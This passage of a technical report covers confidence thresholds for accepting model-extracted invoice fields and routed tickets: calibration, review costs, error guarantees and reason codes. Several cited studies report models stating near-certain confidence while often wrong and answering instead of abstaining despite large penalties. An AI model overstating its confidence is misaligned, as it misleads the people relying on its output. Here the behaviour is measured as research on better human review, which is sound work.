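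At an error cost of 3, the threshold falls to 0.67. A raw score of 0.70 now passes, so the software accepts every total and the 200 errors cost 600. With the recalibrated score, the 300 doubtful totals still go to clerks, and the cost is 363. At an error cost of 50, the threshold is 0.98. Totals with a raw score of 0.99 pass, but only 97 percent of them are right, so using the raw score costs more than reviewing everything.

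Miscalibration therefore changes a decision only when the stated and true probabilities are on opposite sides of the threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that if every estimate is too high or too low by the same amount, the expected cost rises with the size of that bias. They assume that the probabilities are continuously distributed. If a confidence field takes only a few values, the expected cost stays the same as the bias grows until one of the values crosses the threshold, and then it jumps.

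A miscalibrated score gives the wrong cost forecast even when the decisions are right. At an error cost of 5, the forecast based on the raw score is 335, but the company pays 405.

Few companies know exactly what an error costs them, but a rough estimate is often enough. Recalibrated score B leads to the same decisions whenever an error costs between about 1.7 and 33 times as much as a review. A company that estimates the cost at between 3 and 20 times that of a review doesn't need to refine the estimate.

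#### Imperfect reviews and unequal errors

The rule assumes that clerks catch every error. If they miss a share m of the errors, reviewing a record costs r + (1 − p)mw, and the threshold becomes

1 − r / ((1 − m)w).

When an error costs 5, the threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.75 if clerks miss 20 percent of errors, because a review is then less likely to catch an error.

Some errors also do more harm than others. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each of its 15,000 test questions its own penalty for a wrong answer, so each question that has an answer also has its own threshold. Payment software could likewise set a threshold for each invoice. Suppose a review costs €4 and a wrong total costs an average of 10 percent of the invoice amount. The threshold is then 0.50 for an €80 invoice and 0.99 for a €4,310 invoice.

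The software should take that amount from a safer source than the extracted total, such as the purchase order. If the model misreads 4,310.00 as 43.10, the error will appear to cost €4.31 and the threshold will fall to 0.07, so the misreading would get the record accepted.

### Routing support tickets

*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) applied the cost rule to the kind of record this report began with. Four language models sorted employees' IT requests into eight categories, such as Hardware, Access and Purchase, and returned a JSON record with a label and a confidence for each request. Gupta tested each model on the same 1,000 tickets twice, once with only the category names and once with three example tickets per category, for eight conditions in total.

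All eight were overconfident, with raw calibration errors ranging from 0.332 to 0.594. GPT-4o-mini with examples gave a confidence of 1.000 for every ticket but labelled 45.9 percent of them correctly.

Gupta fitted an isotonic map for each condition on 500 other tickets. The maps reduced the calibration errors to between 0.014 and 0.049 but changed AUROC by at most 0.007. GPT-4o-mini's constant confidence of 1.000 became a constant 0.480, and its AUROC stayed at 0.5.

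The study assigned a cost of 0 to a correct routing, 1 to a person's decision and 5 to a wrong routing, so the threshold was 0.80. In seven of the eight conditions, no ticket reached the threshold, and the software sent all 1,000 to a person. In the eighth, Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples, the software routed 19 tickets, all correctly, which saved 1.9 percent of the cost of having a person sort everything. With so few tickets, the true accuracy for those that reach the threshold could be as low as 82 percent.

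Recalibration didn't change the ranking, but it did change the decision. Software that used GPT-4o-mini's raw confidence of 1.000 would have routed every ticket, at an average cost of 2.7 per ticket. Using the corrected confidence of 0.480 keeps the cost at 1.

The same threshold rule worked well for a much simpler classifier, a logistic regression on word counts that had learned the categories from 33,486 labelled tickets. Gupta chose its threshold by comparing costs on a separate set of tickets, then tested it on 9,567 new ones:

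| Policy | Tickets routed | Correct among those | Cost per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route everything | 100% | 84.7% | 0.763 |
| Threshold 0.50 | 81.0% | 92.1% | 0.510 |
| Threshold 0.60 (chosen) | 70.5% | 95.0% | 0.472 |
| Threshold 0.70 | 60.1% | 96.8% | 0.494 |
| Threshold 0.80 | 48.7% | 98.2% | 0.556 |

The best threshold was 0.60, rather than the 0.80 calculated from the costs, because this classifier's scores were too low. The table's figures imply that it was right on about 85 percent of tickets scored between 0.60 and 0.70, above the break-even of 80 percent, and on about 73 percent of those scored between 0.50 and 0.60. A team that uses outcomes to find the threshold with the lowest total cost therefore doesn't need calibrated scores, but it has to repeat the search whenever the costs change. With calibrated scores, it can calculate the new threshold from the formula.

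Gupta repeated the exercise with 16 combinations of costs. In 14 of them, the policy chosen for the logistic regression cost less on new tickets than either routing everything or routing nothing. In one of the other two, a wrong routing cost the same as a person's decision, so no policy could cost less than routing everything.

The study shows that a confidence field can be well calibrated after correction and still leave nothing for the software to accept. It doesn't show that language models are unfit for sorting tickets. Gupta's prompts didn't define the categories, and names such as "Miscellaneous" and "Internal Project" are hard to interpret without a definition. The four models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. The costs are assumptions, and the study assumes that the person who sorts the deferred tickets makes no mistakes.

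### Error targets and review budgets

Many companies set an error target instead of a cost, for example that at most 10 percent of accepted records may be wrong. This is a weaker requirement than a threshold of 0.90, because the target limits the average error over all accepted records, while the threshold applies to each one.

With Score B, 3 percent of the 700 totals at 0.99 are wrong, so a company with a 10 percent error target can also accept 98 of the doubtful totals and stay just under the target. About 60 percent of those 98 will be wrong. At an error cost of 5, accepting them raises the total cost from 405 to about 600. An error target is useful as a limit that a regulator or an auditor imposes, but accepting totals until the limit is reached can be expensive.

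Other companies set the threshold by how many reviews they can do. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii et al., 2026) uses this approach for a small model that hands difficult steps to a larger one. It tries every uncertainty value seen in trial runs as a threshold and keeps the one that produces the planned number of handovers. An invoice team with enough clerks to review 150 of the 1,000 totals would pick 150 of the 300 doubtful ones. At an error cost of 5, the total cost is about 703, compared with 405 if the clerks could review all 300. Each extra review would save the company about the cost of two reviews, which is a reason to hire more clerks.

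### A threshold with an error guarantee

A threshold that meets an error target on test data may miss it on new records, partly because the team chose it for doing well on those data. *Learn then Test* (2021) describes a way to choose a threshold with a guarantee: with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true error rate of accepted records is no higher than the target α. The procedure has four steps:

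1. List the candidate thresholds.
2. For each candidate, assume that the true error rate among accepted records is above α.
3. Calculate a p-value, which is an upper limit on the chance of seeing so few errors if that assumption were true.
4. Keep the candidates whose p-values are small enough to reject the assumption, and use the one that accepts the most records.

One formula for the p-value, which *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives, is

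p-value = e^(−2n(α − ê)²) if ê is below α, and 1 otherwise,

where n is the number of accepted records in the sample and ê is the share of them that are wrong. For score B with a target of 10 percent, the threshold 0.99 has n = 700 and ê = 0.03, so the p-value is about 0.001 and the threshold passes. A threshold of 0.70 accepts everything, with 20 percent errors, and fails.

With a target of 5 percent, the same formula gives a p-value of 0.57 for the threshold of 0.99, so no threshold passes. The formula is simple but conservative, and an exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives a p-value below 0.01, so 0.99 passes. Sample size matters as much as the choice of calculation. If the company had only 140 totals at 0.99, with 4 of them wrong, the exact p-value would be 0.17 and the threshold would fail, even though the observed error rate would still be about 3 percent.

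Testing many thresholds also raises the chance of accepting an unsafe one. If a team tests 20 unsafe thresholds and each has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes may be large. The team can divide δ by the number of candidates, which makes every test stricter. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) describes an alternative that doesn't require dividing δ. The team tests the strictest threshold first, then the next strictest, and stops at the first failure. The order must be fixed in advance. Starting at a threshold that accepts a reasonable number of records also helps, because a very strict one may fail for lack of data and end the search.

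#### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds for any score, calibrated or not, but it requires the outcomes to be recorded correctly and new records to come from the same source as the tested ones. If a supplier switches from PDFs to photographs, the guarantee no longer applies. The records must also be independent. Fields from one invoice often fail together, so a team that counts each field as a separate record will get a p-value that is too small.

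With δ at 5 percent, up to one in twenty teams that follow the procedure correctly will choose a threshold whose error rate exceeds the target, and they won't be able to tell from the test. The guarantee also covers only the average across all accepted records, so the error rate for one type of field can still exceed the target. Teams can avoid this by choosing a separate threshold for each type, but that requires more outcomes.

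### Approving invoice fields

Jin and colleagues used this procedure to measure how many extracted fields a bank could approve without review. They compared the models' written confidence with a score built mostly from evidence outside the models' answers. The score combines 34 measurements, including how sharp the print is, whether ordinary text recognition reads the same characters, whether the value appears in the same place as in earlier documents with a similar layout, and whether a second model extracts the same value. When the two models disagree, the software takes the value with the higher score.

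These are the percentages of fields that the software could approve with a target of at most 10 percent errors:

| Documents | Written confidence (Qwen / Gemini) | Combined score, one model's values (Qwen / Gemini) | Combined score, choosing between both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 1.6 / 0.1 | 39.3 / 42.6 | 49.4 |
| Synthetic invoices | 0.1 / 7.0 | 66.3 / 70.5 | 72.3 |
| Advertising orders | 2.9 / 0.1 | 60.5 / 66.9 | 70.8 |

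Written confidence cleared 0.1 to 7.0 percent of the fields, sampling agreement cleared at most 0.4 percent, and the combined score with a choice between models cleared 49 to 72 percent. Written confidence gave some information about which fields were wrong, but it cleared few fields because even those with the highest confidence included too many errors to form a group that was 90 percent correct.

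The extraction was also poor. Only 51.7 percent of Qwen's values on the real invoices were right, so even a perfect ranking could have cleared at most 57 percent of all the values at this target. The combined score cleared 39.3 percent, more than two-thirds of that maximum.

Jin and colleagues tested two models with reasoning switched off, and one of them, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, is small. A stronger model that reasons about the page first might extract more values correctly and write more useful confidence numbers. The study didn't test such a model, so its figures for written confidence may be too pessimistic for stronger models that reason.

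A 10 percent error rate is also high for payments. At that rate, if an error costs more than ten reviews, approving the fields costs more than reviewing them all. With a target error rate of 5 percent, the combined score cleared 28.1 percent of the fields on real invoices. That would still save clerks a lot of time, but the bank would need its own outcomes to train the score and choose the threshold.

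### When no threshold qualifies

A procedure with a guarantee can also return no threshold. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) considers this result useful because it shows that a model isn't ready to act without review. Shen tested eleven open models with up to 14 billion parameters on two multiple-choice tests, one of school science and one of common misconceptions. For each of the 22 combinations of model and test, Shen used 200 questions with known answers to choose the threshold.

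With a target of at most 20 percent errors, only three combinations got a threshold:

| Model and test | Answers accepted | Errors among new accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, science | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, misconceptions | 43.6% | 14.2% |

In the two science rows, the models were accurate enough for the software to accept nearly every answer, so the confidence numbers had little effect on which ones it accepted. They separated a safer group of answers from the rest only in the last row.

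No combination qualified at the 10 percent target. The small sample explains much of this. With 20 candidate thresholds and δ at 5 percent, a threshold that accepted all 200 answers could qualify with at most 8 errors, or 4 percent. Sampling luck can also prevent a safe model from qualifying. Gemma3-12B got only 10.8 percent of the new science questions wrong, well within the 20 percent target, but no threshold qualified for it. A missing threshold therefore means the evidence is insufficient, and more outcomes may change the result.

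Shen also shows that a team can use the same outcomes both to recalibrate the scores and to choose the threshold, if the recalibration function is strictly increasing, as a logistic curve normally is. Such a function keeps the records in the same order, so a threshold can split them in the same ways as before. The argument doesn't cover isotonic regression, which can map different scores to the same value depending on the outcomes.

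When Shen applied five models' thresholds from the science questions to the questions about misconceptions, every model's error rate exceeded the 20 percent target, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. A team that reuses a threshold from invoices on contracts can expect the same risk.

### Letting the model decide

A developer could skip the threshold and have the model flag outputs for review, by telling it how serious errors are and adding a field such as `needs_review`. For this to work, the model has to estimate its chance of being right, compare that estimate with the correct threshold and act on the result.

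*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* tests whether models do this, with a framework called RiskEval. The researchers told ten models, including Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5-mini, that a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. Answering pays only if

p − (1 − p)λ ≥ 0, which means p ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99 percent sure. The models almost never abstained at any penalty up to 100, even on *Humanity's Last Exam*, where they got most questions wrong. Their stated confidence barely changed either, which is correct, because a penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. Also telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

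The researchers then applied the threshold themselves to the confidence each model had written. The table gives average points at penalties of 10 and above, divided by 1 + λ to put different penalties on one scale. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Last Exam, model decides | Last Exam, threshold applied | GPQA, model decides | GPQA, threshold applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
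| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 | −0.063 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 | −0.181 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 | −0.274 | 0.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | −0.610 | −0.033 | −0.107 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | −0.790 | −0.369 | −0.262 | −0.030 |

The threshold helped every model in the table on both tests. But on *Humanity's Last Exam*, all ten models still scored below zero, the score a program would get by always abstaining. GPT-5-nano came closest to zero. It also stated the lowest confidence, 51 percent on average, so a high threshold removes most of its answers. The comparison with always abstaining shows that a score that improved from −0.517 to −0.169 is still worse than answering nothing.

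The researchers did not recalibrate the models' stated confidence. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, Gemini-3-Flash's stated confidence averaged 89 percent with a calibration error of about 0.50, so many wrong answers passed the threshold. Recalibrated confidence would have led to more abstentions and probably to results nearer zero. GPT-5-nano, by contrast, was underconfident on easy school maths, so applying the threshold discarded correct answers and slightly reduced its points.

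#### Abstaining more without weighing the costs

The prompt's wording may explain part of the result. RiskEval's prompt mentioned abstaining in the scoring rule but then told the model to "provide your best answer". In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions. The prompts stated the required confidence, following a rule proposed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by less than one point.

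The models were abstaining whatever the threshold, but a developer who saw only the 91 percent might conclude that they had become cautious about costly errors. Moon also gave the models the probability that an answer was correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.04.

Applying a threshold to a recalibrated score outside the model worked better at a required confidence of 0.5, when the correction was fitted on the same kind of questions. When the correction was fitted on one set of trivia questions and applied to another, this method did worse at 0.75 than offering the model an "I abstain" option. Like any recalibrated score, an external threshold can therefore fail when the questions differ from those used to fit the correction.

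Models use their confidence when they decide whether to answer, but they may apply the wrong threshold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Gemma 27B was given no threshold and became more likely to abstain than answer only when its confidence fell below 38.6 percent. That threshold would suit a task where a wrong answer is about 1.6 times as bad as a review. When Gemma was given a threshold, it abstained more as the threshold rose.

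#### Conditions under which models respond to costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that some models can take costs into account with enough help. The models made yes-or-no predictions about recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan. Each prompt included a hint with a success rate, for example that 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved. After each prediction, the researchers asked the model in a separate question whether to act on it or pass the case to a person.

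Without information about costs, the eight models differed widely in the probability of being right they required before acting on a prediction. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-9B tended to act when the prediction was only slightly more likely right than wrong, while GPT-5-nano and Llama 4 Maverick tended to pass cases on unless it was more than 90 percent likely to be right. A model's size didn't predict whether it tended to act or pass cases on. A company that changes models could therefore get a very different review queue without changing its prompt.

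DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that an error costs four times as much as passing the case on, which makes the threshold 0.75. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model made the cheaper choice:

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No cost stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0 | 64.7 |
| Cost stated | 63.9 | 75.8 |
| More reasoning | 61.9 | 73.2 |
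| Cost stated and more reasoning | 78.8 | 87.1 |

Stating the cost barely helped Qwen unless it reasoned, but helped GPT-5-mini even with minimal reasoning. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

The researchers also trained Qwen on worked examples that read the success rate from the hint, multiplied the error rate by the cost of an error, and compared the result with the cost of passing the case on. The trained model made the lower-cost choice almost every time, including on a kind of task that wasn't in the training examples. Without the hint, it made up a success rate, usually 75 to 85 percent, and did the arithmetic correctly on the wrong number. At a cost ratio of 4, it made the lower-cost choice in only 48 to 68 percent of these cases.

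This helps explain why the study's results differ from those of RiskEval, where the models had to supply the probability themselves. Reasoning alone doesn't explain the difference, because RiskEval included two reasoning models that also kept answering. An invoice doesn't come with a reliable success rate for extracting its total. A company could give the model a recalibrated probability, but software can compare that probability with a threshold without error and with very little compute, so there is little reason to ask the model to do it.

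Newer and more accurate models don't reliably make better decisions about whether to answer. Half of the questions in UtilityBench should have been declined because information was missing or a premise was false. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75 percent of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 62 percent for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But Sol declined 62 percent of the unanswerable ones, compared with Gemini's 92 percent, and it scored lower than Gemini once Lei and colleagues penalized errors according to their seriousness. In four other tests, switching on reasoning raised accuracy every time, but the models also answered more questions that they should have declined. The penalties are rough estimates because they came from language models' comparisons of how serious different errors would be.

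Training can make a model take the consequences of wrong answers into account. But a fixed penalty for wrong answers teaches only one threshold, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out, so a company that needs a different threshold would need another model. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) puts the required confidence τ in the prompt and gives 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If p is the probability that the model's answer is correct, answering earns p − τ on average, which is better than abstaining only when p is above τ. The paper cautions that this incentive doesn't ensure that the model estimates p accurately.

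### Checking the threshold on new records

The company should fix the threshold and then test it on later invoices, comparing its cost with that of accepting everything and of reviewing everything. It can use the 400 new totals from the recalibration example. Of the 280 scored 0.99, 14 were wrong, and of the 120 scored 0.70, 66 were wrong. If an error costs 5 and a review costs 1, the threshold of 0.80 costs 14 × 5 + 120 = 190. Accepting everything and reviewing everything would each cost 400, so the threshold still saves more than half.

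The error rate among these accepted totals rose from 3 to 5 percent, the target used in the exact test that the threshold had passed. With 280 totals, the true rate could plausibly be between 3 and 8 percent, so the company can't tell whether it exceeds the target. Random audits of accepted records will settle this as more outcomes come in.

The company can see some changes before any outcomes arrive. If the software suddenly accepts 85 percent of totals instead of 70 percent, either the invoices have become easier or the model has started to write higher numbers. The company should find out which before it trusts the extra acceptances.

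A threshold can also save money overall while costing more than full review for one group, such as new suppliers. The company can then raise the threshold for that group, or review all of the group's invoices until it has enough outcomes to set a better threshold.

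## When to ask for a reason instead of a probability

Suppose a clerk opens three held records, each with a confidence of 0.70 on one field (the records are invented):

| Field | Value in the record | What the page shows | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 4,310.00 | A smudge over the second digit | A new scan |
| Total | 4,310.00 | 4,310.00 on page 1 and 3,410.00 on page 2 | The supplier |
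| Order number | PO-5512 | No order number anywhere | The buyer |

Even if 0.70 is the correct probability for all three values, the clerk can't use it to decide what to do next. Rescanning the second invoice would only produce a sharper image of the same two totals. Recalibration wouldn't help either, because both totals would get the same new number.

A reason is useful when the choice of action depends on what is wrong, while a probability helps decide whether an error is likely enough to justify a fixed action, such as review.

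### Conditions for each

A probability is useful to a team that handles many records of a consistent kind and logs their outcomes, because nobody can test the number without those outcomes.

A reason can help before any outcomes exist because a clerk can check it against a single record, which isn't possible with a probability such as 0.70. If the model reports two conflicting totals, the clerk can open the invoice and see whether both appear. But when the model reports no problem, the clerk has nothing to check, and only an audit of such records can show how many are wrong.

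Asking for a reason is also useful when the instructions are ambiguous. If the schema asks for "the total" and the invoice prints one total before a deposit and another after it, the team hasn't defined which answer is correct, and a confidence number may hide that. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that ambiguous questions got lower uncertainty scores than questions the models answered wrongly. A model can give one interpretation a high token probability and repeat it on every run, so sampling agreement is high too. For some models, confidence stated in words detected the ambiguity better.

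A team can use both if it measures how often each reason is right. Suppose a clerk needs d minutes to work out what is wrong with a held record, and an unnecessary remedy wastes w minutes. If a share q of the reasons is right, acting on the reason at once wastes (1 − q)(w + d) minutes on average, because after a wrong reason the clerk still has to work out the problem. Working it out first always costs d. Acting at once is therefore cheaper when

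q > w / (w + d).

If d is 2 minutes and a pointless exchange with a supplier wastes 8 minutes, the reason has to be right more than 80 percent of the time. If the action is a rescan that wastes only 1 minute when it's pointless, the reason has to be right more than a third of the time.

Reasons can also improve a score. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that uncertainty scores predicted errors better when combined with information about whether the question was ambiguous. This held for every model and score it tested. The best combination reached an AUROC of 0.904 on trivia questions. Some of the methods need training examples labelled for ambiguity, which an invoice team would have to produce.

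### A schema with reasons

A reason code is a field that names, from a fixed list, why the answer may be wrong. This is how the second and third records might look with one:

```json
{
  "total_due": {
    "passage": {"page": 1, "quote": "Total payable EUR 4,310.00"},
    "value": 4310.00,
    "doubt": "conflicting_values",
    "doubt_passage": {"page": 2, "quote": "Amount due EUR 3,410.00"},
    "would_settle": "Supplier confirms which total applies"
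  },
  "order_number": {
    "passage": null,
    "value": null,
    "doubt": "not_in_document",
    "doubt_passage": null,
    "would_settle": "Buyer supplies the order number"
  }
}
```

The model quotes the passage before it writes the value, so the quote is already in its context when it writes the value. Software can check whether the quote occurs on the page, at least when the page has a reliable text layer. This check catches invented quotes but not real quotes from the wrong line.

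Each code should lead to a different action:

| Code | Meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| `none_found` | The model reports no problem | Accept, with random audits |
| `illegible_source` | Some characters are unreadable | Rescan |
| `conflicting_values` | The document gives more than one candidate | Ask the supplier |
| `not_in_document` | No passage gives the value | Ask the buyer |
| `unclear_instruction` | The field definition has more than one reading | The developer rewrites it |
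| `no_basis_to_judge` | The model can't assess the value | A clerk does the field from scratch |

The last code is easy to forget, but a strict schema needs it. Without it, a model that receives a blank page still has to pick a code, and `none_found` would send the record to payment. The passage and value fields need to accept `null` for the same reason.

Software can compute some codes from outside checks, without using the model, as in Jin and colleagues' invoice study. A code such as "line items don't add up to the total" is more trustworthy when it comes from arithmetic.

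### Whether models name the right cause

A reason code is generated text, just like a confidence number, so it can be wrong too. The model can write `illegible_source` for a legible digit, or for every field. It can also read the wrong line and then report a smudge elsewhere on the page.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested whether 18 models could identify the source of their uncertainty. They used more than 3,500 questions, some with a definite answer and some that nobody could answer because they were ambiguous or lacked information. The models could answer a question, label it as flawed, or label it as beyond their abilities. The models had no documents or search tools, so many of the questions with definite answers were beyond them.

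The scores in the table are F1 scores, which combine precision P (the share of a label's uses that were right) with recall R (the share of the relevant cases that received the label):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

| Model | Knowledge: flawed question | Knowledge: own limits | Maths: flawed question | Maths: own limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 66.6 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
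| GPT-5 mini | 69.8 | 48.9 | 60.2 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 73.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

Scores around 70 are only slightly better than a program would get by declaring every question flawed. Ren and colleagues weight flawed and unflawed questions equally, so that program would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 66.7. On the knowledge questions, several models barely beat it at identifying flawed questions.

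A model loses points on "own limits" if it wrongly calls the question flawed or if it gives a wrong answer without expressing any doubt. A low score therefore doesn't show which mistake was more common.

Ren and colleagues found misattribution in both directions when they read the models' reasoning. One question, about a joke removed from a Wikipedia page on a leap day, has a definite answer, but models that didn't know it often called the question vague or unverifiable. In a maths problem with a missing quantity, models introduced symbols for the unknown and then reported that they couldn't solve it. A system that made these mistakes when reading invoices would send a readable page back for rescanning, or pass an invoice with no order number to a stronger model that can't find one either.

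Asking for the source of the doubt otherwise did little harm. Accuracy was about the same as when the models could only say "I don't know", and on one set of questions, the two models examined declined to answer about as often under both prompts. When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems alone, rewarding correct answers and correct attributions, its score for recognising its own limits rose from 23.3 to 53.5 on maths and from 7.6 to 20.7 on knowledge questions. Both final scores are still lower than a model would get by always giving the same label.

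None of these tests involved reading a page. Noticing that a page has two printed totals may be easier for a model than recognising a gap in its own knowledge, but that needs a separate test.

#### Faithfulness of written explanations

Sun's thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. A faithful explanation reflects what produced the output, a plausible one makes sense to people, and a useful one helps them achieve their goal. An explanation can have any of these qualities without the others.

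In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) tested faithfulness. Three open models with 9 to 14 billion parameters judged claims against two pieces of evidence, then explained their uncertainty. The researchers measured that uncertainty as the entropy of the verdict,

u = −Σ P(y) log P(y),

where P(y) is the probability of each possible verdict y. Entropy is zero when one verdict has all the probability and highest when all verdicts are equally likely.

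They then inserted a random adjective or adverb into the text and recorded how much u changed and whether the new explanation mentioned the inserted word. Faithful explanations should be more likely to mention a word that changed u a lot than one that changed it little. With ordinary prompting, the correlation between the change in u and whether the word was mentioned was negative in all six combinations of model and data set, between −0.03 and −0.13, so the explanations mentioned influential words slightly less often than unimportant ones.

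A method called CLUE did better. It uses the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others, to find pairs of passages that agree or conflict. It then gives the model the most important pairs before the model writes its explanation. The correlations became zero or positive, but the highest was 0.10, which is very weak. People also rated these explanations as more helpful, though the explanations mentioned at most 44 percent of the pairs the model received.

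The test is indirect, because an explanation could describe a real conflict without repeating an inserted adjective, but it still gives developers a reason to distrust free-text explanations from ordinary prompts. A reason code with a quoted passage is safer, because a clerk can confirm that two totals conflict even if that conflict didn't make the model uncertain.

### A number compared with a marker

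An uncertainty marker is a word the model writes at the point where it becomes unsure. It shows where the doubt is but doesn't explain it. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a model to state a confidence number after its answer and another to write a marker during its reasoning.

For the number, they used the same reward as Damani and colleagues, with its Brier penalty. For the marker, the rewards were:

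| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

Suppose an answer has probability P of being right, and adding the marker doesn't change P. Under these rewards, the average reward is 5P − 2(1 − P) without the marker and 3.5P with it. Adding the marker therefore gives a higher average reward when P is below 2/3.5, or about 0.57. This makes a trained marker much like a probability with a fixed threshold.

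Guo and colleagues used both signals to decide when to look up documents before answering again. They tested 500 questions from each of five sets:

| When the software looks up documents | Correct answers | Questions with a lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 25.9% | 0% |
| Always | 28.4% | 100% |
| Untrained number | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| Untrained marker | 20.5% | 3.5% |
| Trained number | 41.6% | 48.1% |
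| Trained marker | 40.9% | 61.4% |

The trained number did slightly better and used fewer lookups. A lookup is a single fixed action, so a probability should be enough for this kind of task. The marker has the advantage of appearing before the model has committed to an answer. In a separate test, the trained marker together with a small classifier that read the model's activations sent 88 percent of wrong answers for lookup, compared with 15 percent before training.

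Training also improved the answers, so better signals don't account for the whole gain. The results without training matter more to a developer who only writes prompts. Without training, the marker led to a lookup on 3.5 percent of questions, although the model got about three-quarters of all the questions wrong without documents. So an instruction to flag doubts may produce very few flags.

### What people do with numbers, reasons and evidence

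People don't agree on what a displayed confidence means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of AI chatbots. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so the user didn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Most still preferred percentages to labels such as "high".

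In an experiment from the same study, 5,151 US adults each saw one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics calculation or a drug dose. The answer came with a confidence label, a percentage, a more prominent confidence bubble, source icons, source icons with a sentence about confidence, or none of these. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether the answer was correct, and rated it again.

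The displays had small effects. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers marked high confidence at 3.77 on average, and those marked low confidence at 3.62. Source icons with a sentence about confidence got the highest rating for giving enough information to judge the answer, 3.50 compared with 3.34 for the bubble. Once people knew whether the answer was correct, the type of display no longer affected their trust.

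That last result doesn't show that the displays are useless, because a forecast adds little once the outcome is known. The experiment also assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was correct, so the displays contained no information about errors. It measured how people react to a confidence display, but couldn't test whether an accurate one helps them catch mistakes.

In experiments reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 participants read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right. They overestimated accuracy when they read the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations raised their estimates even when the answers were no more accurate.

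The researchers then varied the wording to express low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the confidence they had calculated from the model's token probabilities, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A probability that carries information about correctness can therefore help people even when they see it only as words. The effect of length is a reason to prefer a short code to a paragraph. However, most participants had no expertise in the subjects, and a clerk with the invoice open depends less on the wording.

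#### Access to the evidence

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) compared numbers with reasons. They asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Everyone saw a certainty percentage and could open the two documents behind the verdict. One group also saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, another saw an explanation of its verdict, and a third saw no explanation.

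People in every group rated the documents as the most useful source of information, whether the system was right or wrong. Those who saw an explanation opened the documents less often, but returned to them when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. People who trusted the system more relied more on its explanations and less on the documents.

These ratings measure what people found useful, which may differ from what improved their decisions. The researchers had also lightly edited the explanations, so a company's raw output might be worse. A payment team should worry most about the fall in document use, because a convincing but wrong reason could stop a clerk from looking at the page.

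Evidence also has to be easy to reach. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people clicked on linked sources only 22 to 28 percent of the time. For an invoice, it is probably best to show a cropped image of the passage beside the extracted value.

### Showing where a value came from

VERDICT, a system by Harikrishnan and colleagues, works on the output of a separate extraction model, which it leaves unchanged. For each extracted value, it draws a box around the region the value came from and returns one probability that the value is right and another that the box is right.

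Separate probabilities for the total and its box matter because a correct total can come with a box around the wrong line. A reviewer who sees a low probability for the box knows to search the page instead of trusting the highlighted region.

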